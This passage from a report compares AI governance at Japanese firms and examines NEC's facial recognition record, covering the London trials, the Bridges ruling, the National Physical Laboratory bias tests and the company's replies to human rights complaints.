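NEC credits its Digital Trust Business Strategy Division with its AI principles, and the division also runs the company's work on AI and human rights. In fiscal 2020 NEC gave online training on the subject to about 50,000 people in Japan, and lectures on human rights to key staff in its biometrics business. It also twice consulted a new outside council made up of a lawyer, an academic, a consumer and someone from a non-profit organisation. One of the subjects they discussed was biometric identification, which has since brought NEC most of its complaints. According to NEC's technical journal,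 the Chief Digital Officer is in charge of AI governance and the outside council advises.

In its April 2025 report, NEC said that it uses its own dataset to check AI for bias before shipment, and that it has leaflets explaining its principles to customers. It keeps its internal AI rules confidential. When a system has a problem, NEC tells the affected customer but not the public. With face recognition, the person misidentified is usually not the customer, so NEC would usually not tell them about the problem.

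NTT Data designed its checks for engineers. In June 2020 it began trying out a standard process for developing AI, and in October a service for assessing AI quality. The assessment starts with a questionnaire to identify a project's likely risks. The team then uses a checklist to avoid missing steps, and the assessment ends with a report on whether the team did enough. The criteria include fairness, privacy and security as well as accuracy.

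Shunichi Amemiya's slides for the communications ministry, *NTTデータグループ AIガバナンスの取り組み 2021 update* (2021), describe problems that the assessment found in real projects, which is more than the other companies do. In one case, nobody had settled how the client would use the AI, so the developers trained and tested it on past data that differed from the live data, and it performed poorly. In another, a team had not fixed its evaluation criteria in advance and kept adding more, until the rework overran the schedule. These examples are good evidence that the checks can find faults, but neither fault concerns discrimination or privacy, so they are little evidence about the ethical side of the process.

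NTT DATA has since added an AI Governance Office, a risk management policy for the whole group and an advisory board of experts from universities and research institutions. The company says on its governance page that the group-wide rules under that policy are still in progress.

Hitachi began by reviewing projects at its Lumada Data Science Lab, where AI specialists work on customers' problems. By November 2025 it had a company-wide system under its Chief Legal Officer. Staff assess each project with a checklist at the planning stage, with help from their department's AI governance team. A specialist committee reviews high-risk projects, defined as those that affect human life or fundamental rights, or influence people's emotions and thoughts. A separate AI Supervisory Committee, which invites outside advisers, receives reports of incidents. Hitachi does not say how many projects have gone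 through either kind of review.

In its April 2025 report, SoftBank said it sorts AI projects for review by EU AI Act category, number of users, revenue, and whether they belong to sensitive sectors such as finance and healthcare. Before a release, the data, legal, intellectual property and AI ethics departments meet to review the service, and executives join them for high-risk cases. SoftBank does not release services that fail its quality standards. It also said it had had no AI incidents so far, but this depends on what the company counts as an incident, and outsiders cannot check this.

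### Who decides, who advises and what is public

The table shows the latest known arrangements, which for most of the companies date from 2025 or 2026. Sony's committee details are from 2023.

| Company | Who decides | Who advises | What the company publishes about its reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | AI ethics committee, whose power to halt products Nikkei reported | Outside experts, with no standing panel in the slides | Topics of the assessment and one annual total |
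| Fujitsu | Internal experts, who can reject projects | Six outside experts | Outline of the process and a summary of the outside advice |
| NEC | Chief Digital Officer directs AI governance | Outside council | General outline; detailed rules are confidential |
| NTT Data | Governance office sets rules; project teams apply quality checks | Outside academic board | Development process and anonymous examples |
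| Hitachi | Departments, with a specialist committee for high-risk projects | Outside advisers | Outline of the process |
| SoftBank | Chief AI Governance Officer | Committee of insiders and outsiders | Risk levels and outline of the process |

Outsiders advise all six companies, but insiders make the decisions, and their roles probably matter. Hitachi's chief legal officer has reason to treat AI ethics as a liability to limit, whereas NEC's Chief Digital Officer may also be responsible for increasing use of the technology. SoftBank's Chief AI Governance Officer also oversees information security and risk. The chair of SoftBank's AI ethics committee is a director in the IT division that supervises AI governance, so an insider leads even the group that gives advice.

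An independent body certified that SoftBank manages the AI system behind one service, TASUKI Annotation, in line with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The service prepares data to make generative AI's answers more accurate. SoftBank says it will consider certification for other products.

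## What courts, tests and campaigners found: NEC's facial recognition

Outsiders have been able to check NEC's promises better than the other companies'. NEC sells facial recognition to police forces and border agencies, which answer to courts and regulators, so facts about its products become public that NEC would not have to publish. Its AI principles also cover biometric data and customers' use of its products, which makes a police force's conduct relevant to them. NEC already had a large biometrics business when it wrote the principles. In December 2018 its chief executive reported over 700 biometric installations in more than 70 countries (Niino, 2018, *NEC welcomes greater industry collaboration on facial recognition technology*).

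### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. The software finds each face, turns its features into numbers and scores how similar they are to the numbers for every photograph on the list. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two images and decides whether to have the person stopped.

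With a low threshold, the system recognises more of the people on the watchlist but flags more people who are not on it. A high threshold does the reverse. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with more faces.

The supplier and the police control different parts of a facial recognition deployment. The table draws on the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned the use of NEC's software.

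| Part of the system | NEC | The police |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and its training data | Builds and trains the algorithm | Can have it tested |
| Threshold | Suggests a value | Can change it |
| Watchlist | No role | Choose the people and the photographs |
| Stopping someone | No role | Officers decide after an alert |

### The London trials

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019 with earlier versions of NEC's NeoFace software. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), by two University of Essex academics, covers the last six. Fussey watched officers handle alerts in the control rooms and attended their briefings, while Murray led the legal analysis.

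The software produced 46 matches, of which 42 were suitable for analysis. Officers rejected 16 of these after comparing the images. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had matched 14 incorrectly and eight correctly.

Only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct. Police checked the identities of 22 of the people matched, and 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist. Nobody checked the identities of the other 20, whom officers ruled out or lost, so some of those matches may also have been correct. Human review reduced mistaken stops but did not eliminate them, and Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to presume they should intervene.

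Most of the criticism was about the police. No law explicitly authorised the trials, and Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find them unlawful. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so the system flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser ones. A better algorithm would not have helped with either problem. The trials took place before NEC published its principles in April 2019, so they show why a promise about customers' conduct was needed but can't be used to judge whether NEC kept it.

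### The South Wales case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court over its use of NeoFace Watch. He said he had been in range of its cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force had used the system about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds: the force lacked an adequate legal basis for using the system, its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not met its equality duty.

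The equality ground, which involved NEC, concerned the duty of British public bodies to consider in advance whether a policy could discriminate. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that unbalanced training data can make facial recognition less accurate for some groups, and that South Wales Police did not know what data NEC had used. The supplier's head of facial recognition, Paul Roberts, replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not release its exact makeup, scale or sources, which he called commercially sensitive.

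The judges did not find NeoFace biased and declined to choose between the two experts. They accepted that the secrecy "may be understandable". But they held that the police had their own duty to look into possible bias and could not meet it by relying on a supplier's assurances.

A South Wales Police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct. Alerts were correct 34% of the time for men and 18% for women, although many of the false alerts for women involved two people with very generic features. The officer saw no sign of bias. The court said nobody could tell whether the system was biased without also knowing the race and sex of everyone who had walked past. The system deleted that data almost at once to protect people's privacy, so the police could not check for bias using records of past operations.

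The High Court recorded that South Wales Police had an agreement with NEC by April 2017. The supplier's name changed during the case. Roberts worked first for NEC (UK) Ltd and later for Northgate Public Services (UK) Ltd, which the Court of Appeal treated as NEC's successor in supplying the software. Both companies were subsidiaries of NEC Corporation in Japan, and the principles apply to the whole NEC Group.

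Roberts made his statement in November 2018, about five months before NEC published its principles, so his refusal did not break them. In August 2020, more than a year after NEC had promised transparency and explanation, the judges still described the manufacturer as unwilling to disclose the details. NEC can argue that its promises cover how its AI reaches results and do not require it to open its training data to competitors. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes the promises of little use to someone like Bridges, who wanted to know whether the software was more likely to misidentify some people than others.

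*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a question of who must test a public body's algorithm, the government or the person it affects. The court made the police responsible for testing. The ruling may still put pressure on suppliers, because a police force that cannot inspect the training data needs another way to check the product.

### The 2023 laboratory tests

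Testers could also try the software on people whose identities they knew. The Metropolitan Police won government funding for such a test in August 2021, a year after the judgment, so the lawsuit probably did more than NEC's principles to get NeoFace tested. The force and South Wales Police asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to run the test.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how participants walked past the cameras at five police operations in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. The laboratory later replayed the video through version 4 of NeoFace. To measure false matches, it compared the participants with about 178,000 photographs of other people, in equal numbers from each demographic group. To measure correct matches, it added the participants' own photographs. The police's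 real watchlists had fewer than 10,000 faces, but the laboratory used a longer list to produce enough errors to study.

The table shows the results with the standard face detection settings. The last column shows how many participants the software mistook for someone else at least once.

| Threshold | Correctly recognised | False matches, 178,000 faces | Expected false alerts, 10,000 faces | Participants falsely matched |
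|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 0.004% | none |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 1 Black |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 Asian, 4 Black |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 Asian, 11 Black |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 Asian, 22 Black, 3 white |

Black participants made 29% of the walks past the cameras but were two thirds of the 33 people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. White participants made 45% of the walks and were 3 of the 33. Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at the lower thresholds but not at 0.60 (NEC's default) or above, and advised the police to stay at 0.60 or higher where they could.

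The software's sensible default setting is the best evidence that NEC's promise of fairness has some substance, but the laboratory's finding of "no significant difference" is less reassuring than it sounds. None of the six people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.60 was white, though six cases are too few to establish a pattern or rule one out. The system recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time, against 90% for everyone else. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 5.1% of the time, just above the laboratory's 5% cut-off for significance.

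Age made a clearer difference. The system recognised 84% of participants under 21 and 93% of those over 42, partly because many of the youngest came on the busiest day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the tests confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could only mitigate through settings. The claim about race is largely right. A higher threshold makes false matches rarer, but Mansfield expected that if the settings still allow many, they will fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people. The evidence of sex bias is much weaker, since the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men at the lowest threshold.

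NeoFace had become much more accurate. Earlier versions recognised about 72% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 1,000. With adjusted detection settings and a watchlist of 10,000, the newer version recognised 89% and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000. In a crowd of 12,000, that would cut false alerts from 12 to two. But if two people on the watchlist also walked past, about half of the newer version's alerts would be wrong. This is how the London trials could produce so many mistaken stops even though the software was right about almost everyone who passed.

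The system may perform worse in real operations than in the tests, because the laboratory photographed the participants around the time of their walks, whereas a police photograph may be years old.

The laboratory also tested NeoFace on searches that start from a still photograph, including one an officer takes with a phone. The right person ranked first every time, but everyone in that test was in the database. The police use no threshold for these searches, so the software returns a list of candidates even for someone who is not in the database, and an officer has to recognise that none of them is right.

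### Newer tests of other suppliers

The National Physical Laboratory has recently used the material it collected for NeoFace to test other companies' products in Britain. It tested Cognitec's software, which searches the UK's Police National Database (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), and Corsight's live facial recognition (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). The 2022 recordings have become a standard test set, but the published NeoFace results still cover only version 4.

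In December 2025 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said it had only just learned of "historical bias" in the national database's algorithm. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The algorithm is Cognitec's, so this is not evidence against NEC, but it does show that a test protects the public only if the customer acts on the results and shares them.

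Police forces now have more reason to commission tests. Essex Police (2026) had Cambridge University and the National Physical Laboratory test its live facial recognition algorithm, and cited "relevant case law" as part of the reason. The Metropolitan Police has been expanding its use of the technology. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party member, says the force lacks clear legal authority and that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. An accuracy test cannot settle either point, because the effect on a community also depends on where the police put their cameras and whom they put on the watchlist.

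### Complaints and NEC's replies

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, asks companies to respond to allegations and publishes their answers. Three of NEC's replies show how it uses its principles when challenged.

NEC's reply of April 2021 followed the military coup in Myanmar and did not concern facial recognition. Regalado (2021), in *Asian companies stay quiet as Western peers condemn Myanmar coup*, reported that nearly 50 mostly Western companies had signed a statement of concern, while Asian businesses largely stayed quiet. NEC (2021) said it had built communications networks in Myanmar after the move to civilian government, and would monitor the situation and take "the most appropriate actions". It cited its general human rights policy, not its AI principles. It did not mention the coup, or say whether it still maintained the networks or what it would do if the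 army used them against civilians.

The 2022 complaint about Latin America was more closely related to the AI principles. Access Now, a digital rights group, and three partner organisations said foreign companies were selling surveillance technology in the region without enough transparency, harming democracy and human rights. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now raises concerns about the sale of surveillance technologies*, eight of the 22 companies the Centre approached responded to the allegation. NEC was one of the eight, and one of three that also answered Access Now's questions.

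NEC (2022) said it had supplied cameras, networks and other equipment to cities including Tigre and San Martín in Argentina, and biometric systems to "some customers". It said that before making a proposal, it checks the government's position, the intended use and whether that use is lawful, and goes ahead only if the project fits its principles. It checks again before taking an order. This is the most concrete account of how NEC tries to keep its promise on proper use.

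But NEC did not name the biometric customers. Access Now had also asked when it would restrict sales to a government, and NEC described no such circumstances and gave no example of a sale it had refused. NEC said that if it found human rights violations, it would check the facts and take "appropriate measures", such as talking to the customer. It also said that it does not access the data its systems collect, which is good for privacy but makes misuse harder to notice. It would have to rely on complaints, and Access Now's *Remote biometric surveillance in Latin America* (2023) found no mention of a channel for making them. Access Now still credited NEC with going "one step further" than other companies by having principles on AI and human rights.

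NEC said in its 2019 annual report, under *Initiatives to Ensure Respect for Human Rights*, that it complies with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to the harm. NEC would therefore fall short of a standard it says it meets if it left its customers solely responsible for preventing misuse. It has some influence after a sale because it maintains and updates the Latin American systems.

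In July 2022 NEC answered a complaint about HART, a biometric database that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was developing. Campaigners said that HART would greatly expand surveillance and threaten people's rights, and that NEC was contributing to it. NEC's three-sentence reply (NEC, 2022) describes its AI principles and its respect for human rights, and repeats sentences from its letter about Latin America a month earlier. NEC did not say what it supplied to HART, whether it had reviewed the project or what limits it had asked for.

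### An app for immigration agents

Three and a half years later, in January 2026, the US government disclosed a use of NEC's technology that is a harder test of the promise on proper use than HART was. A DHS inventory named NEC as the supplier behind Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use the app to photograph people and get back possible matches with names and dates of birth. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

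In a letter published by EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, a coalition objected to ICE treating a match as definitive. The signatories knew of no other US law enforcement agency with a policy that allowed this. They cited a report that ICE had wrongly decided a US citizen could be deported based on a biometric match. The mistake could have come from the algorithm, a faulty record or the agents' trust in the result, but only an error in the algorithm would be a fault in NEC's product.

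NEC's contract is with another agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DHS states in the inventory that CBP owns and operates the matching models, and that ICE gets the results through CBP without a contract with NEC. NEC promised to ensure proper use by its customers and partners. CBP is a customer, and passing matches to ICE is part of how it uses the product, even if ICE itself is neither a customer nor a partner on a narrow reading. If the promise covers only the agency that signed the contract, other agencies can avoid it by getting results through that agency. NEC could ask CBP for conditions on sharing matches, such as a rule that no agent may treat a match as proof of identity.

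NEC still works with CBP. In October 2026 its technology was among the systems being tested on pedestrians at the Progreso border crossing, according to *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, 2026).

### The other five companies

There does not seem to be comparable outside evidence on how Sony, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NTT Data or SoftBank apply their AI principles. None of them was among the 22 companies asked about Latin America, and none made the software in the British tests described here. The certificate for SoftBank's data service covers how the company manages the system, not how accurate or fair the results are. Fujitsu has faced severe criticism in Britain over Horizon, the Post Office accounting software whose faults contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions. However, Horizon is not AI and is much older than Fujitsu's AI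 principles.

NEC's record is not a reliable guide to the records of the other five companies, because police facial recognition is unusually contentious and its mistakes are unusually easy to detect. Someone it wrongly flags finds out when an officer stops them, whereas someone an AI system wrongly turns down for a loan or a job may never learn that AI was involved.
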